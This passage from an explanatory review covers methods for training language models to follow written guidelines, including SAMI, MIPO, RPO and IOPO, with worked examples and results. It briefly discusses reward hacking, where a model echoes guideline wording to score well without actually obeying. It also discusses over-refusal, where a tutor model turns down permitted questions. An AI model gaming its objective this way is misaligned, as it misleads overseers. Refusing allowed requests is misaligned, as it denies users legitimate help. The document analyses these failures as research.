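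*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) avoids the first problem by using one model as both teacher and student. The student writes answers without a system prompt, and the same model, with the training switched off and the constitution in its prompt, scores them. Training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. The contrast is between the model with the constitution and the model without it, so there are no chosen and rejected responses.

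*CARL* (2026) uses ordinary pairs to make a similar contrast for planning tasks. The chosen response correctly answers a query that states a constraint, and the rejected response answers the same query without the constraint. For the tutor, the rejected response would be whatever a general assistant says about a headache, which probably includes suggesting a painkiller. These bad answers are more natural than those produced by asking a model to break the rule, though some may satisfy the constraint by chance.

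Some recent training on constitutions doesn't use pairs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) combines imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores responses against the constitution. One of the constitution's five rules is to prefer certain cheeses. Such a preference has to come from the constitution, so it shows the effect of the training more clearly than a rule such as "be honest", which the model already partly follows before this training.

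Developers have published less detail. Maiya and colleagues report that Anthropic bases its character training on Constitutional AI and that OpenAI trains models towards its Model Spec, a document listing desired behaviour, but that neither has disclosed the full procedure. According to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, Meta used human revisions in developing Llama 3.1, apparently to make the chosen responses much better rather than to keep them close to the rejected ones.

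*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training on over 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. The developers credit the contrast between chosen and rejected responses with teaching the model the constraints in an instruction, and their main example of success is length control. They built the writing pairs from sampled responses scored by a reward model, but had people construct and label the pairs for instruction constraints by hand.

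## How can training contrast the guidelines themselves?

In Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information (SAMI), which Fränken and colleagues developed at Stanford in 2024, the model answers the same query under different guidelines. Training then makes each answer more probable under the guideline that produced it and less probable under the others. Unlike the pairs in the previous section, these answers don't need to be labeled as better or worse. For the headache query, SAMI would match response A (a painkiller and its daily limit) with the clinic's guideline and response B (find a parent or teacher) with the tutor's, though neither answer is better overall.

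The method depends on Fränken and colleagues' hypothesis that a model pretrained on enough text already has a weak statistical connection between a description of a behaviour and the behaviour itself. If so, further training only has to strengthen this connection, without anyone supplying example answers or preferences.

### How much an answer reveals about its guideline

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the model answers the headache query under the clinic's guideline or the tutor's. An observer who knows the query and both guidelines, but not the result of the toss, reads the answer and guesses which guideline was used. If the model answers the same way under both, the observer can only guess at random, but if it always names a painkiller under one and never under the other, the observer is always right.

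Conditional mutual information measures how much the answer helps the observer, averaged over queries:

$$I(Y;C \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{P(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The capital letters stand for the response, guideline and query as random variables. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response when the guideline is unknown, which is the average of $\pi(y \mid x, c)$ over the possible guidelines. A response that is three times as probable under its own guideline as on average contributes $\ln 3$. "Conditional" means that the observer already knows the query, so differences between answers to different queries don't count toward the measure.

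Information is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. A choice between two equally likely guidelines, like a fair coin toss, carries one bit, or $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, so an answer can give at most that much information about which guideline was in force.

Computing the mutual information exactly would mean averaging over every response the model could write. SAMI instead raises a lower bound, a quantity that on average can't exceed the mutual information and that the trainer can compute from a few samples.

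### Matching responses to guidelines

The lower bound is called InfoNCE and comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It is based on a matching task, which *Multi-label Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2020) describes as picking an item's true partner out of several candidates. If the task is easy, the items and their partners must be closely connected.

Such a test usually requires a separate network to score how well two items match. But *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that when the conditional probability is known, its logarithm is an optimal score. A language model provides this probability, so SAMI doesn't need a separate network.

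Suppose the trainer has $K$ guidelines, $c_1$ to $c_K$, and the model has written one response under each, $y_1$ to $y_K$. The *contrast over guidelines* takes each response and compares its probability under its own guideline with its average probability under all of them:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}$$

The *contrast over responses* takes each guideline and compares the probability of its own response with the average probability of all the responses under that guideline:

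$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)}$$

SAMI's objective averages the two, which Fränken and colleagues say is more stable than using either alone. In both formulas, the numerator is also one of the $K$ terms in the sum below it, so the fraction can't exceed $K$ and its logarithm can't exceed $\log K$. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), a physics paper that uses the same bound, notes that the bound is loose when $K$ is too small for the amount of information being measured.

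For a worked example with two guidelines, suppose the model gives the two headache responses these probabilities. (Whole responses are really far less probable than this, but only the ratios matter.)

| | Clinic's guideline | Tutor's guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Response A, written under the clinic's guideline | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Response B, written under the tutor's guideline | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The contrast over guidelines compares probabilities within each row. Response A has an average probability of 0.007, so it contributes $\ln(0.010/0.007) = 0.357$. Response B has an average of 0.005 and contributes $\ln(0.008/0.005) = 0.470$. The mean of the two contributions is 0.413 nats.

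The contrast over responses compares the values within each column. The average under the clinic's guideline is 0.006, which gives $\ln(0.010/0.006) = 0.511$. The average under the tutor's guideline is also 0.006, which gives $\ln(0.008/0.006) = 0.288$. The mean of these two results is 0.399. Averaging it with the contrast over guidelines gives an objective of 0.406 nats, out of a possible 0.693.

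Each training step raises the probabilities 0.010 and 0.008 and lowers the other two. If the two guidelines had no effect on the answers, the entries in each row would be equal and the contrast over guidelines would be zero.

With two guidelines, the contrast over responses is closely related to DPO. For the clinic's guideline, it equals $\ln 2$ minus the DPO loss with A chosen, B rejected, $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. So SAMI uses preference pairs in a sense, but which response counts as chosen depends only on which guideline it was generated under. SAMI also has a contrast over guidelines, which DPO lacks.

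### When some responses are more probable overall

The contrast over responses needs an extra assumption. Some responses are probable under any guideline, so the right score for picking out a given guideline's response is $\pi(y \mid x, c)/P(y \mid x)$ rather than $\pi(y \mid x, c)$ alone. Fränken and colleagues drop the denominator by assuming that $P(y \mid x)$ is the same for all the sampled responses. They also assume that the trainer samples constitutions uniformly and independently of the query, which is easy to arrange.

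In the example, the responses have average probabilities of 0.007 and 0.005, so the assumption is slightly wrong. Including the denominators would give 0.417 instead of 0.399. Suppose response B were instead a stock phrase, ten times as probable under both guidelines, at 0.020 and 0.080. It would still be four times as probable under the tutor's guideline as under the clinic's, so the contrast over guidelines would stay at 0.413 and the version with denominators at 0.417. But the contrast over responses would fall to 0.119. B would now be more probable than A under the clinic's guideline, and training would push the two apart four times as hard as before, although the connection between guidelines and responses hadn't changed.

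*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) proves that conditional InfoNCE is a lower bound on the conditional mutual information whichever score it uses, so the wrong score only loosens the bound. The wrong score's effect on training may matter more. If a response is 50 tokens longer than another and the extra tokens have an average probability of about one half, its probability is lower by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Unless the trainer corrects for length, the contrast over responses will then mostly reflect which response is shorter.

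### The training procedure

SAMI works as follows:

1. A language model writes some guidelines and an opposite for each. In the dialogue experiment, the opposite of giving detailed answers is to give vague and ambiguous ones.
2. The trainer combines these into constitutions. One helpfulness guideline and one harmlessness guideline, each with its opposite, make four constitutions.
3. For each query, the trainer picks two constitutions and the model writes a response under each.
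4. The model computes the probability of both responses under both constitutions, which fills in a two-by-two table like the one above.
5. The trainer takes a few gradient steps to raise the objective, then uses the new model to write responses for the next round.

Training runs for three rounds. Each round restarts from the original pretrained model and carries over only the latest model's responses. The rounds take two, four and six gradient steps of 128 queries each, so the final model is only six small updates away from the original. The largest experiment uses twice as many steps.

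Fränken and colleagues describe this as training without human oversight, though they shortened the dialogue guidelines by hand, and they discarded responses that began with "I'm sorry" so that the model wouldn't learn to be evasive. Claude Opus, which wrote many of the guidelines, had been trained extensively on preferences, so a later experiment used a weaker model to write them.

### Dialogue and length-corrected win rates

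The dialogue experiment trained Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with no instruction training. GPT-4 compared responses written under the constitution that asks for both helpfulness and harmlessness, using 250 queries that test helpfulness and 250 that test harmlessness.

| Test queries | Against Mistral 7B before training | Against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 66% | 54% |
| Harmlessness | 77% | 57% |

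When asked how to pick a lock, the original model gave instructions, while the trained model pointed out that this is often illegal and suggested a locksmith.

These win rates are corrected for length, which mattered because SAMI had made the answers longer. For example, suppose the trained model's answer is longer for 200 of 250 queries and wins 75% of those, but wins only 45% of the other 50. The ordinary win rate is 69%, while the corrected rate is the plain average of 75% and 45%, or 60%. This keeps a model from gaining an advantage just because its answers are longer more often, but it doesn't adjust for how much longer they are. In the later rounds, the trained model's win rates against the original were higher without the correction.

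The win rates against Mistral-7B-Instruct don't fully support the paper's claim that SAMI aligns models better. With 250 queries, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about three percentage points, so 54% (55% in the paper's abstract) is within chance variation of an even result and 57% is only a little outside it. Still, it is remarkable that a few gradient steps on unlabelled data brought the model roughly level with one that had been through standard instruction training.

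### Summaries with weak and strong guideline writers

The second experiment trained Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B to write concise and comprehensive summaries of Reddit posts. It compared guidelines written by Claude Opus with those written by the much weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. The win rates are not corrected for length because brevity is an explicit part of the guidelines.

| Trained model | Guideline writer | Against its own original | Against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
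|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The weak writer's guidelines worked about as well as the strong writer's. This makes sense, since the writer only has to name a behaviour and its opposite, such as "brief" and "lengthy", which doesn't take much skill. The result is good evidence that the gains don't come from a stronger model passing on its knowledge through the guidelines.

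Mistral 7B lost both comparisons with its instruction-trained counterpart, while Mixtral won both. But Mixtral is a bigger model and was already slightly ahead before SAMI training, so its size explains part of the margin. Some of the wins over the untrained models also have little to do with the guidelines. One published summary by the original Mistral 7B repeats the same sentence about a worried boyfriend until it is cut off. The trained model's summary of that post doesn't repeat itself, so a judge would prefer it under almost any guideline.

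### Guidelines the model has not seen

The third experiment is the most relevant to supplied guidelines. Claude Opus wrote twenty guidelines for summaries, each with an opposite, such as using pirate jargon versus standard formal language. Each constitution combined two guidelines chosen at random. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on fifteen guidelines and held out the other five.

After three rounds, the trained model won 60% of comparisons with the original model on the training guidelines and 63% on held-out guidelines. When it reasoned about the constitution before writing its summary, it won 68% and 67%, respectively. Given a constitution that required as few words as possible, the model summarized one post about life after a long relationship as "Person feels confused after long-term relationship. Wants advice on how to flirt/date."

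The training therefore taught the model something more general than fifteen separate styles, though it's hard to say how much more general. Judging by the order of the published list, the held-out guidelines asked for satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic summaries, and the training set already included humorous and sceptical ones. All of these are styles, and none is a prohibition like the tutor's. The experiment compared the trained model only with the original pretrained model, so it doesn't show whether SAMI improves on a model with ordinary instruction training. Win rates measure how well the model follows each constitution, but they don't directly measure how much its answer changes when the constitution does.

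### An unexplained measurement

Fränken and colleagues also report the bound. For the untrained Mistral 7B, it was 1.27 on helpfulness queries and 1.91 on harmlessness queries, and it rose during training. But the bound can't exceed the logarithm of the number of constitutions compared. The dialogue experiment had four, so 1.91 is above the maximum of $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats. With natural logarithms, 1.91 would require at least seven constitutions.

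The paper doesn't state the unit or how many constitutions were used in this calculation. If the figures are in bits, both fit within the maximum of 2, but then the untrained model was already at 95% of that maximum on harmlessness queries. If the two contrasts were added instead of averaged, the maximum would double to 2.77 nats, and both figures would also fit. Neither explanation matches the published loss function, which uses natural logarithms and averages the two contrasts.

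Another problem with treating the figures as mutual information is that the bound assumes the responses are random samples from the model, but in these experiments the model always wrote the most probable next token. More generally, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information. On their account, contrastive training works because the model learns useful probability ratios, whether or not the estimate is accurate. SAMI's training results would then still hold. This account fits the data here, since the initial value for Mistral 7B was only 0.10 on summaries, less than a tenth of its value on dialogue, yet the eventual win rates over the original model were similar.

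### Being different and being obedient

SAMI rewards answers that reveal which guideline the model was given, whether or not they follow it. Suppose the model ended every answer under the clinic's guideline with the word "clinic" and every answer under the tutor's with "tutor". An observer would always identify the guideline correctly, and the objective could reach its maximum, even if both answers recommended the same painkiller.

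The published examples contain something similar but milder. After training, Mistral 7B began one answer about pranks with a pen by saying what it could not do "as per the constitution". When its constitution asked for "detailed and insightful" responses, it introduced a pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful", though the recipe had eight ingredients and the original model's had nine. Echoing a guideline makes it easy to match the answer to that guideline, so the objective probably encourages it. Such an answer may also get a higher rating from a judge that compares it with the constitution.

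The objective also doesn't specify which answer goes with which guideline. If a model recommended medicine as a tutor and refused to as a clinic, its answers would identify the guideline just as well as an obedient model's. Training produces obedience only because the model already tends to obey. If it tends to do the opposite, SAMI should make it less obedient. This could happen in practice, since one of Castricato and colleagues' models, before its training, mentioned a subject slightly more often when told to avoid it. Before using SAMI for "never recommend a medicine", a trainer would need to check that the instruction already makes the model recommend medicines at least somewhat less often.

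Govande (2024), in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, ran into the related problem of too weak a connection when trying to train Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model, on its own responses, which gave too little signal. Govande instead used responses from the instruction-trained version of the same model. This departs from SAMI's original premise, because the instruction-trained model has already learned from demonstrations and preferences.

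The objective also depends only on ratios between probabilities. If all four probabilities in the headache table shrank to a tenth of their size, the objective would stay at 0.406. The model could therefore stop writing either sensible answer and shift the probability to other text without worsening the objective, much as likelihood displacement can occur under DPO. Fränken and colleagues report that SAMI produces gibberish when training goes on too long, so they took very few steps. They also tried a KL penalty like the one used in reinforcement learning, but it didn't help in early tests.

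The researchers also found a bias towards longer answers, which they compare to a similar bias in DPO and attribute to how the method normalises for length. Asking for concise summaries counteracted the bias in the summarisation experiments, but this won't suit a clinic that wants thorough answers.

Finally, SAMI strengthens the connection between responses and guidelines as much for bad guidelines as for good ones. Two of the four dialogue constitutions included instructions to disregard ethics and the law, and training on a pair that includes one of them makes the harmful answer more probable under that constitution. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could train models to follow harmful principles. Their win rates cover only the helpful and harmless constitution, so it isn't known how much more likely the trained model became to give harmful answers under the harmful ones.

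### Comparisons with DPO and imitation

Govande's experiments are the closest to an independent test of SAMI, though Govande was also at Stanford and thanks Fränken and his laboratory. The first experiment used about 20,000 prompts on subjects from mathematics to roleplay, each with a constitution of two guidelines, such as "think step by step" and "write responses in LaTeX" (a typesetting language). Govande fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model to imitate the good responses, then trained one copy further with DPO and another with SAMI.

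When GPT-4 judged which response followed the constitution better, SAMI beat the imitation-only model 58% of the time and the DPO model 57.5% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the responses without seeing any constitution, the three models' win rates against each other were between 49% and 51%. This is a fairly good result for controllability, since SAMI followed its guidelines more closely without a general loss of quality, though it would disappoint someone who only wants a better assistant. Govande calls the results preliminary, and SAMI's advantage varied a lot between subjects, with the smallest gains in coding and science.

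In the second experiment, contrasting "think step by step" with "answer concisely" improved Mistral 7B's performance on school mathematics, but training it only to imitate the step-by-step responses worked better.

| Training | One attempt | Ten attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMI | +1.1 points | +3.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Imitation | +3.2 points | +10.1 points | +5.0 points |

Govande suggests that SAMI diluted its training by giving equal weight to the guideline on LaTeX, which does nothing for accuracy. Another, simpler reason to expect this result is that SAMI uses half its training on the other side of the contrast. That half helps the model switch to concise answers, which someone who always wants step-by-step answers doesn't need.

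### A fixed measure of the connection

SAMI measures a model's success using probabilities from the model being trained. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, warn that this may invite reward hacking, in which a model raises the measure without behaving better. Their method, Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), uses a fixed reference model to measure the connection between prompt and response.

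MIPO builds ordinary preference pairs from a single model. The chosen response is the model's answer to a query with the right context in the prompt, and the rejected response is its answer with that context missing or replaced by a random one. For the tutor, the rejected response might be what the model says about a headache when it has no guideline. MIPO then trains on these pairs with standard DPO. The pairs resemble RLCD's, but MIPO doesn't need anyone to write an opposite for each guideline.

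Nam and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, training on these pairs is equivalent to maximising the reward

$$r(x,c,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

with a KL penalty. This is the same ratio as in the definition of mutual information. In the headache table, response A has a reward of $\ln(0.010/0.007) = 0.357$ under the clinic's guideline, and response B has $\ln(0.002/0.005) = -0.916$. By the solution that underlies DPO, with $\beta = 1$, the ideal trained model multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of its reward. A was five times as probable as B under the clinic's guideline, and afterwards it is about 18 times as probable. MIPO thus exaggerates whatever difference the guideline already makes. It needs an existing connection in the right direction just as SAMI does, but it can't invent new signatures and be rewarded for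 them, because the reference model would have to find them probable already.

The MIPO experiments test personalisation, so the context describes a user instead of stating an institution's rule. The query "Explain random variables", for example, might come from someone with a doctorate in mathematics or from a seventh-grader. Five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters improved by 3–16% over the same sort of model given the context in its prompt, with an outlier of 51% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. All five had already had instruction training, which makes this a harder test than SAMI's comparisons with untrained models. It is still unknown whether MIPO works as well for prohibitions.

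MIPO can also treat the query itself as the context, by pairing a model's answer to one question with its answer to another. This raised scores on mathematics and multiple-choice questions by 1–4% on average. Nam and colleagues argue that SAMI can't be used for such tasks because it needs a constitution separate from the prompt. However, Govande used SAMI for mathematics by adding guidelines about how to answer, although the gains were small.

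A method described in terms of mutual information does not necessarily contrast guidelines. In *InfoPO* (2025) and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), the variable $C$ can be a label that records whether a response was preferred, so someone still has to supply the preferences. *InfoPO* derives DPO as a special case of this formulation.

### Choosing guidelines before training

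A contrast between two guidelines can teach a model little if the model treats them alike. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Sufficiency Index to detect this before training. Its guidelines were the editorial policies of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, where the researchers worked, and a language model wrote the opposites. The index combines several measures of how well the guidelines predict the model's text and how clearly the real ones can be told apart from their opposites. The low-scoring sets shared much of their wording with their opposites, while the high-scoring ones shared less and described a procedure to follow.

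ENIGMA adds a SAMI-style contrast to reinforcement learning that otherwise rewards only the format of the model's reasoning. It also penalizes changes to the model's internal representations. In experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, guidelines with a high index gave steadier training and better benchmark results. The reported score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose by 6.92 points, or 51% in relative terms. This implies a rise from about 14% to 21%, still below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so some of the gain may come from the model producing more answers in a valid format. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the score rose by 12.11 points, from about 38% to 50%. Neither benchmark tests whether the model follows the broadcaster's editorial policies.

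### Other ways to do without labels

The idea that pretraining already contains the needed connection has also led to methods that don't contrast guidelines. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes that pretrained models encode the values of many groups, and that finding the most coherent set of judgments for a group can bring out its values. The criterion is whether one group's answers are consistent, rather than whether two groups' answers are easy to tell apart, though a consistent set can still misrepresent the group.

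Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, more directly address the gap between answers that differ and answers that obey. They split an instruction into its separate requirements and train a classifier to predict whether a response meets each one, using labels derived from the instructions themselves. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for each requirement it meets. For the children's tutor, a good classifier would check whether the answer recommends a medicine, so the model would get no reward for mentioning the constitution.

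## What do contrasts across different queries teach?

Every guideline has a scope, the set of queries for which it changes the right answer. The tutor's guideline, "never recommend a medicine", covers "What should I take for a headache?" but not "What did people take for a headache in ancient Egypt?", which a child might ask for a history project. A tutor that sends this child to a parent over-refuses, meaning it turns down a request that its guideline allows.

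Preference pairs for the first query can't prevent this, because "never recommend a medicine" and "never mention a medicine" fit them equally well. Only a query that one rule covers and the other doesn't can separate the two. Such queries teach most when their wording is close. Take a guideline against helping anyone hurt another person, and these two queries:

- "How do I poison my flatmate?"
- "How do I poison the rats in my flat?"

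A model that refuses every query containing "poison" gets the first query right and the second wrong, while one that treats both as household problems does the reverse. Training on both queries penalises each shortcut.

### Comparing responses across a batch

*Relative Preference Optimization* (RPO; Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO, which compares responses to the same query, by also comparing responses to different queries. For a training batch of eight queries, DPO makes eight comparisons, while RPO makes 64 because it compares every chosen response with every rejected one. RPO can also use "unpaired" data, in which the chosen and rejected responses come from different queries.

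For the chosen response to query $i$ and the rejected response to query $j$, RPO computes the score

$$s_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_j^- \mid x_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j^- \mid x_j)}\right)$$

The loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(s_{ij})$ over all the comparisons. The weight $\omega_{ij}$ depends on the distance $d_{ij}$ between the two queries:

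$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-d_{ik}/\tau)}$$

To measure the distance, a small separate model turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

The paper describes $d$ as a cosine distance but writes it as $\cos(\cdot,\cdot)$, which usually means cosine similarity. Using similarity would give the *least* related queries the most weight. The published code computes one minus the similarity, so $d$ is a distance. *Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a version for image generators, defines it the same way.

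Suppose we compare a chosen response with two rejected responses whose queries are at distances 0.1 and 0.8 from its own query, with $\tau = 0.5$. The unnormalised weights are $e^{-0.2} = 0.819$ and $e^{-1.6} = 0.202$, which become 0.80 and 0.20 after dividing by their sum. Reading $d$ as similarity would swap these two weights. If the batch also contains the rejected response to the same query, at distance zero, the three weights are 0.49 for that response, 0.41 for the near query and 0.10 for the far one.

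### What the RPO experiments found

Yin and colleagues trained LLaMA2 and Mistral models on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also trained Mistral on OpenAI's dataset of forum-post summaries. For both datasets, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the test set. Yin and colleagues also tested the dialogue-trained Mistral on AlpacaEval 2.0. The baselines include PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm; IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting; and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. The table gives win rates in percent.

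| Method | Dialogue, LLaMA2-7B | Dialogue, LLaMA2-13B | Dialogue, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 45.9 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| PPO | 50.4 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 39.8 | 15.0 |
| IPO | 53.9 | 46.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 | 21.6 |
| DPO | 63.7 | 63.3 | 72.3 | 48.8 | 30.8 |
| KTO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 39.5 | 15.1 |
| RPO, unpaired | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 50.4 | 31.2 |
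| RPO, paired | 68.8 | 72.7 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 38.9 |

RPO came first in every column, but some of the margins are small. Each dialogue win rate comes from 256 comparisons, so RPO's 6.3-point lead over DPO on Mistral amounts to 16 extra wins. That lead shrank to between 1.8 and 2.7 points when the models sampled with some randomness instead of always choosing the most probable token. The eight-point lead on AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, is better evidence.

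An ablation, in which the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, suggests that weighting comparisons by similarity helps. The Mistral dialogue win rate was 68.4% when all 64 comparisons had equal weight, 69.9% when each query's own pair had a weight of 0.8 and the others shared the rest equally, and 78.5% when the weights depended on distance. DPO's win rate was 72.3%. On LLaMA2-7B, all nine combinations of three embedding models and three temperatures beat DPO. Increasing the number of queries on each processor from two to eight raised the win rate from 71.5% to 78.5%, probably because a larger batch is more likely to contain related queries.

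But it is less clear that RPO teaches a model anything about when an answer to one query doesn't suit another. As an example, Yin and colleagues take related prompts on photosynthesis and on sunlight in plant growth, and say that RPO treats a poor answer to the second as unsuitable for the first. However, the formula includes each response only under its own query. RPO never computes the probability of the sunlight answer as a reply to the photosynthesis prompt, so it uses the same probabilities as DPO. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, it also pushes every chosen response up equally, as DPO does, and divides an equal total downward push among the rejected ones. The comparisons across queries mainly affect which responses training keeps pushing on later.

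The gain may also come from a smaller effective $\beta$ than DPO's, since RPO multiplies $\beta$ by a weight in each comparison. DPO's own win rate fell from 72.3% to 58.6% as $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.8, and Yin and colleagues report no value below 0.1. This can't be the whole explanation, since equal weighting also shrinks $\beta$ and did worse. For image generators, Gu and colleagues moved the weight outside the log-sigmoid, where it no longer changes $\beta$, and got better results.

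### Can responses to different queries be compared?

A good theoretical objection to RPO is that preferences within a query don't determine how rewards compare between queries. Adding five to the reward of every answer to the flatmate query would not change any preference between those answers, but it would change every comparison with an answer to the rat query. In DPO the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel because both answers are to the same query. Across queries, a difference of $\beta\log Z(x_i) - \beta\log Z(x_j)$ remains, and RPO leaves it out.

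Yin and colleagues reply that the weights make it harmless to assume a constant $Z$, because similar queries should have similar values of $Z$ and very different queries get a small weight. They still list this assumption as a limitation and suggest training a network to estimate $Z$.

The reply is only partly convincing. Each unrelated query gets a small weight, but a batch contains many of them. In a batch of eight where the other seven queries are all at distance 1, each of those seven has an unnormalised weight of $e^{-2} = 0.135$, so together they make up 49% of the total weight. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar values of $Z$, which depend on how well the reference model already answers each query. A model may answer the rat query perfectly and the flatmate query badly.

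The omission probably does less damage in practice than the theory suggests. $Z$ doesn't depend on the model in training, so leaving it out can make some pushes too strong or too weak, but it can't turn an upward push into a downward one.

RPO learns from preference data that contains no written guidelines. To use RPO with a guideline, a trainer would add the guideline to the prompt, choose queries from both sides of its boundary, and label each response by whether it follows the guideline. This would also weaken the objection, because "follows" and "breaks" mean the same thing for both queries. Suppose following the guideline has a reward of 1 and breaking it a reward of 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model follows the guideline half the time on the flatmate query and always on the rat query, the omitted difference is about $0.1 \times \ln 2 = 0.07$, which is small compared with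 the reward difference of 1. Yin and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Varying the instruction

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, found a way to compare across prompts in which $Z$ cancels exactly. Their method, Input-Output Preference Optimization, takes two instructions that differ in a few constraints, and a response that fits each. For example, instructions 1 and 2 could be the headache query with the clinic's guideline and with the tutor's, and responses 1 and 2 the painkiller answer and the referral to an adult. Let $r_{ij}$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio for response $j$ under instruction $i$. The paper writes the loss as a long sum of comparisons between inputs and between outputs, which simplifies to

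$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_{11} + r_{22} - r_{12} - r_{21}\big)$$

The sum adds the terms for the two matching combinations and subtracts those for the two mismatched ones. Each instruction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both $Z$ terms cancel. A response's general popularity also cancels. If a stock phrase becomes ten times as probable under both instructions, the sum doesn't change, whereas SAMI's contrast over responses was distorted by such a phrase.

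The drawback is that a large preference for the right response under one guideline can offset a preference for the wrong response under another. Suppose the model prefers the right response by 3 under the clinic's guideline and the wrong one by 1 under the tutor's. The sum is 2, and the weight on further training falls to $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, although the model is still more inclined than before to recommend a painkiller under the tutor's guideline. A separate DPO loss for the tutor's pair would have a weight of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

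The researchers built the data from about 119,000 instructions averaging 4.4 constraints each. They had Qwen2-72B-Instruct add, delete or revise constraints so that the existing answer no longer complied, then write a new answer and score it. They kept only answers with full marks. The table compares models' percentage scores on two benchmarks. IFEval uses constraints that a program can check, such as word limits. On TRACE, the researchers' own benchmark, GPT-4o judges whether a response satisfies every constraint. The TRACE column covers instructions with several constraints.

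| Training | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Qwen2-7B, TRACE | Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 51.6 | 54.5 | 74.3 | 52.9 |
| DPO with deliberately worsened answers | 52.7 | 67.2 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| DPO-style comparisons on IOPO's data | 56.7 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 69.0 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 70.7 |

The third row uses the same instruction pairs as IOPO but compares only responses. For Llama on IFEval, this achieves nearly all of IOPO's gain over DPO, so the benefit there came more from the pairs of similar instructions than from the new loss. Averaged over all benchmarks, the full loss added about 1.5 points for both models. It also needed twice as much memory as DPO and about 30% more training time.

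### Different words with the same meaning

A controllable model should change its answer when a guideline's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. "Never recommend a medicine" and "don't suggest any medicines" should have the same effect. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains for this stability with a method called CoIN, which adjusts the model's hidden representations, the internal numbers it computes for a text. CoIN pulls together the representations of an instruction and its paraphrase when both have the same input and output. It pushes apart the representations of cases that share an instruction but differ in input and output, such as a grammar check on a correct sentence and on a faulty one. It also uses an ordinary imitation loss to preserve the model's ability to write.

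Yan and colleagues used CoIN, a contrastive method, to train Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 52,000 examples, each paired with a paraphrase. They compared it with a copy trained on the same data without the contrast, and tested both on instructions worded differently from those in training. CoIN raised accuracy from 69.2% to 71.1% on clean instructions, and from 63.1% to 67.5% when words were replaced with near-synonyms. It also helped with typos and with random characters at the end of the instruction. Paraphrases were the only variations in the training data, so the benefit extended to kinds of changes that were not in training.

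These were all classification tasks with fixed answers, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, so the results may not carry over to open-ended guidelines. The loss also never contrasts two instructions with similar wording and different meanings. "Never recommend a medicine" and "never recommend a medicine without naming its limit" share most of their words, but a model that treated them alike would be keeping its behavior stable when it should change. IOPO trains on this kind of difference, so the two methods could complement each other.

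### Reversed and overlapping instructions

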